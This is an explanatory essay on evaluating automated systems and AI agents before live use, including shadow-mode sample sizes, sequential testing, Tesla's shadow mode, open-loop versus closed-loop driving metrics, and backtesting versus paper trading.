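A shop that wants to know which of two systems makes fewer ordinary errors needs fewer cases, though still more than most people expect. To tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, a tester needs about 356 trials of each system, according to *Physical AI*, if each system gets its own cases. In shadow mode the comparison is paired, as it was for the two credit models. If d is the share of cases in which exactly one system is right and g is the gap between their success rates, then for the same confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the gap,

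n ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

If exactly one of the two systems is right in 20% of cases, the tester needs about 157 cases judged by both, instead of 356 for each. Pairing helps less when the systems tend to err on different cases. At the refund desk the program was wrong on 7.4% of requests and the staff on 6%, and they disagreed on 11%. The formula gives about 4,400 requests, or nine days, if reviewers judge all 480 or so disagreements. Nine days might be enough to compare the rates of ordinary errors, but would leave serious failures almost untested.

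### Clusters and seasons

These calculations assume independent cases. If one customer sends five requests about the same faulty kettle, the program will probably get all five right or all five wrong. Suppose the 10,000 requests came from 4,000 customers, and the program always gets a customer's requests all right or all wrong. The shop then has only 4,000 independent cases, and its bound after a clean trial rises from 3 in 10,000 to 7.5 in 10,000. Usually the dependence is partial, and the bound falls between those two figures.

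Running an agent several times on one stored case does not add cases either, although it does show how much the agent's answers vary.

Requests also vary over time. A trial in February contains no Christmas returns, however many requests it covers. The shop should list the events that change its work, such as sales, product recalls and a new returns policy, and either run the trial through them or replay them from the archive.

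### Looking at the results early

Managers rarely wait until the last day to look at the results. If a manager checks the comparison every evening for twenty days and stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% test, the chance of declaring a difference where none exists is about 25%, because each check is another chance for random variation to pass the test. Extending a trial because it produced a failure has the same effect, unless the organization set the rule for extensions in advance.

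A *sequential test* allows the manager to look after every case. Abraham Wald developed the best-known version, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to AI agents, with an example in which the tester wants to know whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. The test works as follows:

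1. Start a score at zero.
2. After each success, add ln(0.80 / 0.90), which is −0.118.
3. After each failure, add ln(0.20 / 0.10), which is +0.693.
4. Pass the agent if the score falls to −2.25, fail it if the score rises to +2.89, and otherwise run another case.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. Each failure cancels about six successes.

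*AgentAssay* calculates that a test of fixed length would need about 109 cases, while the sequential test would need an average of 52 for a good agent and 34 for a bad one. The figure of 34 is too low. Wald's formula gives an average of about 54 cases for either agent, and no test with the same error rates can average fewer. That is still about half as many as the fixed-length test needs.

Sequential tests do little to shorten a trial meant to show that a failure is rare. They can end the trial of a bad system after its first few failures, but a good system still needs 300,000 cases without a failure. They work only when outcomes arrive promptly, which rules them out for loans. A trial that stops after 54 cases will also have covered very few kinds of day.

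### Testing the hard cases more often

Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by spending it on the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose 2% of the shop's requests are for large or complicated orders, and the reviewers have time for 400 requests. A random sample would contain about eight of the hard ones. Instead they check all 200 hard requests and a random 200 of the other 9,800. (The figures are invented.)

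| Kind of request | Share of all requests | Reviewed | Program wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Hard | 2% | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The program was wrong on 34 of the 400 requests, or 8.5%, but weighting each group by its real share, as in the earlier review of disagreements, gives an error rate of 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 15%, or about 2.3%. The reviewers also have a usable estimate for hard requests, which eight cases could not have given them. The estimate for ordinary requests is noisier, because each one reviewed stands for 49 others. The same correction works for an existing set of test cases, which often has a different mix from live use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out.

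Concentrating on hard cases can greatly shorten the search for rare failures. Suppose the program can refund ten times the price only on foreign-currency orders, which make up 1% of requests. A target of 1 failure in 100,000 requests then becomes 1 in 1,000 foreign-currency requests, and 3,000 of those without a failure are enough. At five a day, collecting them live would take 600 days, but the shop could replay 3,000 old ones in an afternoon. This works only if the failure cannot happen on other requests. A shadow run over ordinary requests can test that assumption, because it can turn up failures that nobody thought to look for.

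### Qualifying an agent on cases it has not seen

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Scale AI, turns several of these precautions into a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use. In the test, each agent read a patient's hospital record, answered an audit question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence. Answers above a confidence threshold were accepted automatically, and the rest would go to a human reviewer. The target was for the agent and reviewer together to be right at least 76% of the time.

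The researchers ran 16 agents on 750 cases, split at random into two halves. They used the first half to choose each agent's threshold, aiming five points above the target to allow for luck. They then scored each agent on the second half with its threshold fixed. An agent qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its result reached 76%.

Fifteen of the 16 qualified. The exception, GLM-5.2, scored 76.2%, above the 76% target, but its lower bound was 72.5%. Proving that 76.2% is above 76% would take on the order of 100,000 cases. One of the fifteen, Gemini 3.1 Pro, qualified only by sending every case to a reviewer. Across the range of targets tested, 95% of the frozen policies qualified with the five-point margin and 46% without it.

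The procedure also showed that two models with similar accuracy needed different amounts of human review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 needed 29.6% because Claude's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

The weakest part of the evidence is the assumption by Chatrath and colleagues that a human reviewer would get 90% of the escalated cases right, since nobody actually reviewed them. They report that Claude Sonnet 5 would fail if that figure fell below 68%, and GPT-5.6 Luna if it fell below 89%, so a slightly worse reviewer would be enough to make Luna fail. The test also replayed stored cases, and its target of 76% is modest. Even a perfect score on the 375 held-out cases could not rule out a failure rate of 0.8%.

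A refund desk could follow the same steps live, choosing its threshold on the first ten days and qualifying the program on the next ten. If the program failed and the engineers adjusted it, they would have to qualify it again on later requests, as with the bank's corrected credit model. Chatrath and colleagues also require a full new run after a material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. A 600-day trial would therefore count only if the shop and its supplier made no material changes to the program for more than two years.

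## When the system's actions change what it sees next

At the refund desk, approving one customer's request has little effect on the next one, so each extra day of the trial adds evidence. In driving, every turn of the wheel changes what the cameras show a moment later. A shadow run of any length doesn't test how the system handles the results of its own steering, because a person is steering throughout.

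Shadow mode is an *open-loop* test, meaning that the candidate's decisions do not affect the inputs it receives next. In a *closed-loop* test, the decisions take effect, on a real road or in a simulator, and change those inputs.

Suppose a car is travelling in the middle of its lane at 30 metres a second (about 67 miles an hour), with 0.9 metres between its side and the line. The driver keeps it there for an hour, while the candidate, running in shadow mode, keeps choosing a heading half a degree further to the right. The log shows an average difference of only half a degree. If the candidate were steering, the car would move 0.26 metres to the right every second (30 × sin 0.5°) and cross the line after about three and a half seconds, unless the candidate steered back. The log can't show whether it would, because the driver never let the car get close to the line.

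### What Tesla said its shadow mode would do

Tesla was learning from its customers' driving before it used the phrase "shadow mode". When it launched Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in October 2015, chief executive Elon Musk said that each driver using it became an "expert trainer" (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*).

In September 2016 Tesla announced that its cars would rely more on radar. Radar can give false alarms when the road dips under a bridge or rises towards an overhead sign, because the car appears to be about to hit the structure. Under the company's plan, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016), the cars would at first only record where such objects were. Each car's computer would then "silently compare when it would have braked to the driver action" and upload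 the result. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla would use the data to build a list of harmless objects, and that the cars would not act on radar until "the data shows that false braking events would be rare".

A month later Musk said Tesla would fit every new car with the hardware for full self-driving and run the software in shadow mode, to record when it might have avoided or caused an accident. Chapman (2016), in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, reports that Musk hoped to show regulators statistically significant data showing that the software would save lives, after which Tesla could "allow it to take action".

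Tesla described the method again in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International, about its testing in the year to the end of November 2017. Features in shadow mode ran in the background on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, "without actuating vehicle controls", and Tesla compared them with Autopilot and with what drivers did. The company said it had not tested any car in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year, so it had no disengagements (occasions when a human takes over from the software) to report.

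Shadow mode suits the radar problem well. The software only has to decide whether an object is in the way. If a driver passes under the bridge at full speed, nothing was in the way, so the software would have been wrong to brake there.

Accidents are harder to judge. If a driver runs into the back of a van and the log shows that the software would have braked 0.8 seconds earlier, an engineer can calculate whether the car would have stopped in time. But if the driver stayed in lane when the software would have moved into the path of a motorcycle, the log shows only the motorcycle riding past, and the engineer has to work out whether the rider would have braked. Accidents that the software would have caused are therefore hidden in logs of ordinary driving. Unless engineers search those logs as carefully as they search the records of real accidents, a count of accidents avoided and caused would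 make the software look safer than it is.

### Collecting training data and proving safety

Most public information about how the mode works concerns training. At a 2019 investor event, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's computer vision work, gave the example of a neural network predicting that a car in the next lane is about to cut in, and another program checking a few seconds later whether the car did. This is a sound use of shadow mode, provided that the network predicts what happens while the human keeps driving.

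Tesla's cars upload only some of what they see. Conditions called triggers make a car save and send a short clip. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, each clip is several megabytes, and cars collect them "only in limited scenarios". In a May 2017 software update, Tesla told owners that it wanted short videos to teach its software to recognise lane lines, street signs and traffic lights, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot data*. Later that year, a hacker who examined the software found that it could recognise construction zones in the background, and owners noticed larger uploads. Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* connects the two.

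By 2021 Tesla had turned the process into a loop. It ran a network in shadow mode, collected clips in which the network seemed to be wrong, labelled them correctly, retrained the network and sent it out again. The newsletter Dynamically Typed, summarising a talk by Karpathy, reports that one data set went through this loop seven times and ended up with a million ten-second videos.

A million such videos amount to about 2,800 hours, or about 83,000 miles at 30 miles an hour, while Tesla referred to billions of miles of driving data in its letter to California. The engineers picked the clips because they showed something difficult, so the clips are useful for training but don't represent ordinary driving. As with the refund desk's hard requests, estimating the error rate in ordinary driving would also require a random sample. The billions of miles don't count towards a proof of safety either,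 because people drove them.

The extent of Tesla's shadow mode is disputed. Some Tesla owners argued that it did not exist in the form Musk had described, and one pointed to how little data the cars uploaded. That is weak evidence, since a car can compare its own decision with the driver's and send only the result. 42how, a Chinese trade site, spoke to managers at carmakers and self-driving companies and concluded that shadow mode may have been "mythologized". Public accounts support the view that Tesla ran networks silently and used the results for training, but they do not include the tally of avoided and caused accidents that Musk had in mind for regulators.

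### Why small errors add up

Many driving programs learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. People mostly drive well, so the recordings contain few views from a car drifting out of its lane. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a program strays from what a human would do, it can enter situations that were rare in its training. It is then more likely to make another mistake and stray further. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small error in keeping to the centre of the lane that builds up until the car leaves the road.

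In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who worked on robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs 0 if it goes well and up to 1 if it goes badly. Let ε be the candidate's chance of departing from the expert's choice at a step, averaged over the situations that the expert reaches. This is what a shadow run measures, with the incumbent as the expert. Their bound is

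candidate's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T² × ε

Until its first mistake, the candidate is in the same situations as the expert, so ε applies. After that mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar, and the bound assumes the worst case, in which every remaining step goes badly. Since ε is an average over T steps, a candidate could have its whole error probability, T × ε, at the first step. A mistake there spoils all T steps, which gives T × ε × T. If the errors are spread evenly over the task, the worst case is about half that, ε × T(T + 1) / 2.

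If a candidate has a 1% chance of a stray step at each step, about 40% of 50-step tasks will contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.4). How much that matters depends on whether the candidate can recover.

| Steps in the task | Tasks with at least one stray step | Average bad steps, if it always recovers at once | Average bad steps, if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.5 | 10.9 |
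| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0 | 37.2 |

In shadow mode, both kinds of candidate would show 99% agreement at each step, but in live use on a 100-step task, one would do 37 times as badly as the other.

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The candidate acts, an expert marks what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the developers retrain it on those. If a single mistake can then add at most u to the loss over the rest of the task, the extra loss grows with u × T × ε instead of T² × ε. But ε has to be measured in situations that the candidate itself reached, and a shadow run contains none of these. Yang and colleagues report that newer methods of training driving programs still follow this pattern. Developers can also alter recorded drives so that the car appears to be off course and train the program to steer back,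 a technique that Guan and colleagues trace to a system called ChauffeurNet.

### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Researchers have tested many driving programs both on recorded drives and in simulators, and compared the results. The usual open-loop score is the *displacement error*, the distance between the program's planned path and the path the human drove. In 2018 Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found that a low prediction error on recorded drives did not necessarily mean good driving in a simulator, and that two models with the same error could drive very differently. Prediction error matched driving quality better when they chose the test data and the measure of error more carefully.

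Daniel Dauner and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023 with nuPlan, a benchmark that scores driving programs both open-loop and closed-loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that displacement error showed no meaningful correlation with closed-loop driving, and that the program with the best open-loop scores in the 2023 nuPlan competition did poorly when scored closed-loop.

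Displacement error can also reward a program for continuing the car's recent motion. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a "blind" program that received only the car's own motion, with no camera images, and still matched the best displacement scores on a widely used set of recorded drives. About three-quarters of the scenes in that set were simple straight driving.

In a shadow run, the candidate usually receives the car's speed, which reflects the driver's decisions. If the driver has begun to brake for a child, the candidate can correctly propose braking because the speed is falling, without having detected the child. In live use, no driver would brake first to provide that cue. An engineer can look for this problem by checking whether the candidate called for the brakes before the driver touched them.

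*NAVSIM* introduced an open-loop test meant to be more informative. The program sees a real scene once and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The simulator checks whether the car collides with anything or leaves the road. Either failure lowers the score, usually to zero. The rest of the score depends on progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision.

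The researchers also removed easy scenes. On the full set of drives, a program that simply kept its speed and direction scored 79%, against 91% for human drivers. After the filtering, it scored 22% and the humans 95%. Easy cases in an unfiltered shadow run likewise narrow the gap between a poor system's score and a good one's.

To see whether the new score predicted how well a program would drive, the researchers ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned programs through a closed-loop simulator. The new score matched the closed-loop results better than displacement error did for every type of program. The match was closer when the closed-loop runs lasted four seconds instead of fifteen, as expected if errors build up over time. Making the other cars react to the test car had little effect, although the simulated drivers followed a simple rule and may have been easy to deal with. The researchers warned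 that a high score does not always mean good closed-loop driving, and recommended testing in a reactive simulator as well.

Wang and colleagues at Bosch then compared published *NAVSIM* scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in a simulator. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the programs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

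| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.59 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 |
| Making progress | 0.83 |
| All of these and comfort, combined | 0.90 |

In a separate group of seven programs, the figure for displacement error was −0.36. A perfect predictor would have scored −1, because a smaller error should mean better driving.

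The program SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight in *NAVSIM* and the third-best combined score, but it came fifth in the closed-loop test, Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution. Bench2Drive multiplies a program's score by 0.7 each time it drives too slowly and by 0.7 again if it runs out of time, so a program that does both keeps 49%. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses almost nothing in *NAVSIM*, but over several minutes it may miss a green light, wait through the red and fall behind schedule.

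Other road users add to the gap. In *NAVSIM*, if the test car cuts off another driver, that driver keeps following the recorded path, so the manoeuvre may look safe. In a reactive simulator, the driver may brake or swerve. Wang and colleagues argue that no open-loop score can remove this difference. Trading firms have a similar problem because their own orders move the price.

This is encouraging for open-loop tests, but it is based on only eight programs. A rough calculation puts the true correlation between about 0.5 and 1 for the combined score, and between about −0.4 and 0.9 for collisions. The Bench2Drive results mostly come from single runs, and a repeat of the same program can differ by about five points. All eight programs had collision scores between 97.8% and 99.5%, so they are hard to rank on that measure. The low collision correlation of 0.45 does not show that open-loop tests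 fail to predict collisions, because the researchers compared the collision measure with a driving score that depends heavily on finishing the route, rather than with the number of closed-loop collisions. Bench2Drive is itself a simulation, so a program's rank there may differ from its rank on the road.

A shadow run may predict live results best when the candidate is a new version of the previous system. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together predictably as engineers used more data and computing power for one family of models. The relationship did not hold between families. A company that keeps the shadow scores and later live results of earlier versions can check whether the scores predicted the results for its own system before relying on them.

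### Simulating what the human prevented

Waymo has filled in some missing outcomes by simulation. When its cars drove with a trained person behind the wheel, the person sometimes took over, and then nobody could see what the software would have done. In a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, Waymo described re-simulating these moments. The method works roughly as follows:

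1. Load the recorded scene up to the moment when the person took over.
2. Let the software continue driving in the simulator.
3. Model how the other road users would have responded.
4. Record whether the car would have touched anything, and how hard.

Waymo counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects in this way, of which 18 were real and 29 happened only in the simulator.

Waymo's software was already driving, so the simulation had to cover only the seconds after a takeover. In a shadow run the human drives the whole way, so engineers would have to start a simulation at each serious disagreement. The software might have avoided that situation if it had been driving for the previous ten minutes.

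The result also depends on how the simulated people behave. Suppose the software would have braked hard from 20 metres a second, with another car travelling 24 metres behind at the same speed. If both cars brake equally hard, the second avoids a collision only if its driver reacts within 1.2 seconds (24 / 20). The log does not show that driver's reaction time, because nobody actually braked. A single simulation would end in a safe stop if it used a reaction time of one second, and in a crash if it used one and a half. Engineers can instead run the scene many times with reaction times taken from real drivers and report the share of runs that end in a collision. They can also test the simulator on recorded cases where the human did brake and the car behind responded.

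### AI agents that take several steps

AI agents have the same problem whenever a task takes more than one step. Suppose the refund desk replaces its program with an agent that can look up an order, write to the customer, question the warehouse and pay refunds. In shadow mode, the agent reads a request about a broken lamp and writes to the customer asking for a photograph. The copy path blocks the message, so the customer never sees it. Meanwhile, a staff member phones the customer and pays the refund.

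In shadow mode, the agent cannot receive the photograph it asked for, so anything it does after the request belongs to a conversation that never took place. Lookups cause less trouble because the agent can usually do them for real with a read-only account. The difficulty starts with the first action that would have changed something or prompted a reply.

| Method | What the agent works from | Main weakness |
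|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first blocked action | The real case | Later steps go untested |
| Simulate the reply and continue | Its own earlier actions and invented replies | The result depends on the simulator |
| Reset to the incumbent's state at every step | The real case, including everything staff have done so far | The agent never has to live with its own mistakes |

Stopping is the simplest method and gives the cleanest evidence. The shop learns whether the agent asks sensible first questions, but not whether it can read a photograph, keep track of a long conversation or avoid paying twice.

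The shop could let the agent finish the task by having a language model play the customer, using the details of the real case. The simulated customer may be more patient, clearer or more honest than a real one, so an agent that does well with it might struggle with people who answer a different question from the one it asked. The shop can test the simulation by comparing simulated replies with real ones in cases where the agent and the staff asked the customer for the same thing.

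Resetting uses much more of the live data. At each step the agent receives the full record up to that point, including what the staff did, and proposes the next action. The shop records the proposal and resets the agent to the real case. This measures the ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound but doesn't show whether errors build up. It also has the same leak as the driver's speed. If the staff have already asked the warehouse whether the lamp came back, the agent can infer that they doubt the claim without having spotted anything suspicious itself.

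The shop can learn more from a reset run by finding the first disagreement in each request. In an invented example, the run covers 1,000 requests of six steps each, and the agent differs from the staff on 120 of the 6,000 steps, or 2%. Those 120 steps could be spread over anywhere from 20 to 120 requests, and in the log they fall in 95. In the other 905, the agent would have taken the same actions as the staff at every step. It would have received much the same replies, so the real outcomes of those requests are a fair guide to what would have happened with the agent in charge.

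Reviewers then need to examine only the 95. If nobody knows how they would have ended, between 0% and 9.5% of all requests could have gone wrong because the agent acted differently from the staff. The shop can narrow that range by simulating each of the 95 ten times from its first disagreement, with different replies each time. If 380 of the 950 simulated runs end badly, an estimated 38 requests, or 3.8% of the total, would have gone wrong. Some disagreements will be harmless, for example where the agent asked for the photograph before the order number and the staff asked for the order number first.

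Two things weaken this method. The agent's messages will be worded differently from the staff's, and a customer may respond differently to a curt request than to a friendly one. An agent that gives different answers on different runs may also match the staff today but not tomorrow, so the shop should repeat part of the run to see how often that happens.

The method also works less well as tasks get longer. If each step has a 1% chance of departing from the incumbent's, about 60% of 50-step tasks match throughout, but only 5% of 300-step tasks do. For long tasks, the shop has to let the agent act in a copy of its environment. This is fairly easy in programming, where GitHub's shadow evaluation already gives an agent a spare project to change. A shop can also copy its order database, but it cannot copy its customers, so it still has to simulate their side of the conversation.

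## Paper trading and live results

Unlike the refund desk, a trading firm can use public prices to work out what a trade would have earned without making it, provided the order would have been too small to move the price. The firm can then try the same strategy with real money, so trading is one of the few fields in which people have measured the gap between simulated and real results.

A *backtest* replays a trading strategy on past prices and adds up the profits and losses it would have made. In *paper trading*, the strategy uses live prices to decide what to buy and sell, but its orders go to a simulated account. This is shadow mode for traders, though there is often no existing system to replace. A bank that backtests a credit model only compares forecasts with outcomes, whereas a trader also has to assume the price at which each order would have gone through.

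Strategies tend to perform worse in live trading than in backtests, for two reasons. First, a firm that tries many strategies and keeps the best will often keep a lucky one. Second, real orders cost money, arrive late and move prices. Rule 4.41 of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission requires a warning about both problems beside simulated futures results. The warning mentions the benefit of hindsight and says that the results may not properly account for market conditions such as a lack of buyers and sellers.

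Traders usually compare strategies by the *Sharpe ratio*, which measures return against risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average excess return / standard deviation of excess returns) × √(number of returns per year)

Excess return is the return above what a safe investment, such as a government note, would have paid. A strategy with an average daily excess return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.05 × √252, or about 0.8, over a year of 252 trading days.

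### The best of many tries

With one year of data, the estimated Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy is close to a random draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With y years of data, the standard deviation shrinks to 1/√y. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the best of N such draws:

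expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (1/√y) × [ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)) ]

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve that a share p of draws fall below. For ten strategies and one year, Z⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Z⁻¹(0.963) is 1.79, so the result is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best, 1 year of data | Expected best, 5 years of data |
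|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

All of these strategies have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The formula assumes the strategies are unrelated, so a thousand small variations on one idea count as far fewer than a thousand tries.

Bailey and colleagues advise against trying more than 45 independent strategies on five years of data. Beyond that, they write, a researcher is almost guaranteed to find a worthless one with a Sharpe ratio of 1. That claim is a little strong, since the best of 45 worthless strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 1 only on average, and the chance that at least one reaches 1 is about 44%. But a computer can try 45 strategies in seconds, and few people who publish a backtest say how many they tried.

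Holding back some of the data does not solve the problem, because the researcher may already know how prices moved in that period, or may go back to the held-out data after each failure. The same four researchers proposed a test that uses all the data in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014). Its steps are:

1. List the daily profits of every strategy tried, in one column each.
2. Cut the days into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
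3. Take half of the blocks and find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Find where that strategy ranks among all the others on the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat this for every way of choosing half of the blocks, which for 16 blocks is 12,870.

The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the share of repeated data splits in which the strategy that performed best on one half of the data falls below the median on the other half. At around 50%, choosing the best past performer works no better than choosing at random.

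In one example, the researchers generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 rules of the form "buy on a certain day of the month and hold for so many days". The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, although the prices contained no real pattern. The test gave a 55% probability of overfitting. The researchers then added a monthly pattern to the prices. The best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only a little, to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

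The test works only if the researcher includes every strategy tried. It also can't detect wrong estimates of trading costs or the use of data that nobody had at the time, since those errors inflate the results in both halves.

### What happens on later data

*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading strategies with at least six months of results on later data. The strategies came from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and tested trading programs. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, so it was nearly useless for choosing between strategies. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtest, as would be expected if users selected the versions that backtested best. A model that combined many features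 of the backtests explained 17% of the variation.

Professionals' strategies also perform much worse after the backtest. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies that investment banks developed and promoted, which found a median deterioration of 73% between the backtest and the live period. The results come from indices rather than investors' accounts, so the live period is closer to paper trading than to real trading.

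Neither study can separate bad luck in selection from the fading of a real market pattern. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, came closer by splitting the time after a discovery in two. They took 97 characteristics that published studies had found to predict share returns, such as a company's size or its recent price rises. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares expected to do best and betting against the fifth expected to do worst.

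| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's own data | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After that data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff compare each predictor's returns with its own earlier record and estimate a decline of 26% before publication and 58% after it. Selection accounts for at most the 26%, because some traders will have heard of a finding before the journal printed it. They attribute the other 32 points to investors who read the studies and traded on them, since returns fell less for shares that are costly to trade, where patterns are harder to exploit.

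The drop in predictors' Sharpe ratios may be getting bigger. Later research, listed among the French fund manager CFM's *Academic Papers*, finds that the year of publication explains 30% of the variation in the size of the drop. The drop grows by five percentage points with each later year of publication, which fits both heavier searching for predictors and faster copying of them.

Paper trading would have exposed the decline that occurred before publication, because it uses prices that did not exist when the researchers chose the predictor. It could not have predicted the decline after publication. Other investors' reactions to a known pattern are an example of a problem that also arises outside trading, because people adapt to a rule once it is in use.

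### A trade that gains on paper and loses money

Suppose a strategy buys 10,000 shares when the last traded price is £10.00 and sells them an hour later at £10.05. The backtest assumes that both orders go through at those prices and records a gain of £500. (The figures are invented.)

In the real market the strategy buys at the prices sellers are offering and sells at the prices buyers are bidding. The lowest offer is £10.01 when the strategy places its buy order, but it rises to £10.02 before the order arrives. Only 4,000 shares are available at that price, so the strategy buys another 4,000 at £10.03 and the last 2,000 at £10.04. When it sells, the highest bid stays at £10.04 during the delay, but the strategy sells only 4,000 shares at that price, another 4,000 at £10.03 and the last 2,000 at £10.02. The broker charges 0.05% on both the purchase and the sale.

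| Item | Effect | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the backtest | | +£500 |
| Gap between buyers' and sellers' prices | −£200 | +£300 |
| Delay | −£100 | +£200 |
| Size of the strategy's own orders | −£160 | +£40 |
| Fees | −£100 | −£60 |

A paper account that used live quotes, measured the delay and charged the fees would have shown a gain of about £100. The strategy actually lost £60, and the difference is the effect of its own orders, called *market impact*. A careful simulator can estimate part of this effect from the number of shares on offer at each price, but it cannot determine whether sellers would have withdrawn their offers on seeing a large buyer, or whether the price would have fallen back within the hour.

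Market impact grows with order size. A common rule of thumb is that an order moves the price by about the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of the day's trading volume. If a stock typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2%, and an order for 4% moves it by about 0.4%. Buying and then selling therefore costs up to 0.4% at the small size and 0.8% at the large one. At those costs, a strategy with an expected gain of 0.5% before impact would make money at the small size and lose it at the large one.

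Some strategies avoid paying the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices by placing a bid and waiting for someone to sell at that price. Most exchanges fill orders at the same price in order of arrival, so the result depends on the strategy's place in the queue. Suppose it places 100 such bids. The price then rises in 50 cases, where a filled bid earns £30, and falls in the other 50, where a filled bid loses £20. A simulator that assumes every bid is filled reports a gain of £500. In live trading, when the price is falling, enough people sell to reach everyone in the queue, so all 50 losing bids are filled. When the price is about to rise, few people sell, and perhaps only 20 of the 50 winning bids are filled. The strategy then loses £400 (20 × £30 − 50 × £20).

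### Which errors live prices remove

| Source of error | Backtest | Paper trading on live prices | Small real orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a strategy that happened to suit past prices | Present | Removed | Removed |
| Using information from the future | Possible | Removed | Removed |
| Delay | Assumed | Measured | Measured |
| Place in the queue | Assumed | Assumed | Measured |
| The strategy's effect on prices | Assumed | Assumed | Measured, but only at that size |

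If a firm paper-trades many strategies at once and promotes the best performer, selection bias reappears. The winner then needs a further test on new prices, as a winning challenger model does at a bank.

Paper trading also takes a long time to show that a strategy is good. By the same 1/√y rule, the margin of error on a Sharpe ratio after one year is about 2 either way. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 typically needs about four years of results before a true ratio of zero can be ruled out. After four weeks, the standard deviation of the estimate is 3.6, so almost any score could be luck.

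A firm that can afford small real orders can measure their effect on the price by choosing at random which of the strategy's signals to act on. If the price rises by an average of 0.05% in the minute after a buy signal that the firm ignored, and by 0.12% after one that it traded, its own buying probably caused the 0.07% difference. The firm would have to repeat the experiment before trading larger amounts.

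### AI agents in backtests, paper trading and live trading

Backtests are especially problematic for agents built on large language models (LLMs) because the text a model learned from often covers the period being replayed. The model may then remember how prices moved instead of predicting them, as Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* points out. Traders call this *look-ahead bias*. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, warns that past outcomes can also reach an agent through the documents it retrieves, its stored memory and its prompts. Matching news to prices by calendar day can also leak information, since the agent may trade at the afternoon's closing price on news that came out that evening.

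Live tests avoid these leaks. But *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) notes that a live test cannot be repeated, because each trading day happens only once, and that two agents are comparable only if they traded on the same days.

The most useful evidence comes from *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which put the same methods through all three kinds of test. The researchers ran 32 methods on ten large cryptocurrencies. In a backtest over 2025, 23 of the 24 methods that used conventional machine learning to predict prices made money. None of the other eight did, including six based on language models. The researchers then paper-traded 14 of the methods on an exchange's simulated accounts from June to September 2026. Only two of the eight conventional methods made money, while all of the other six did.

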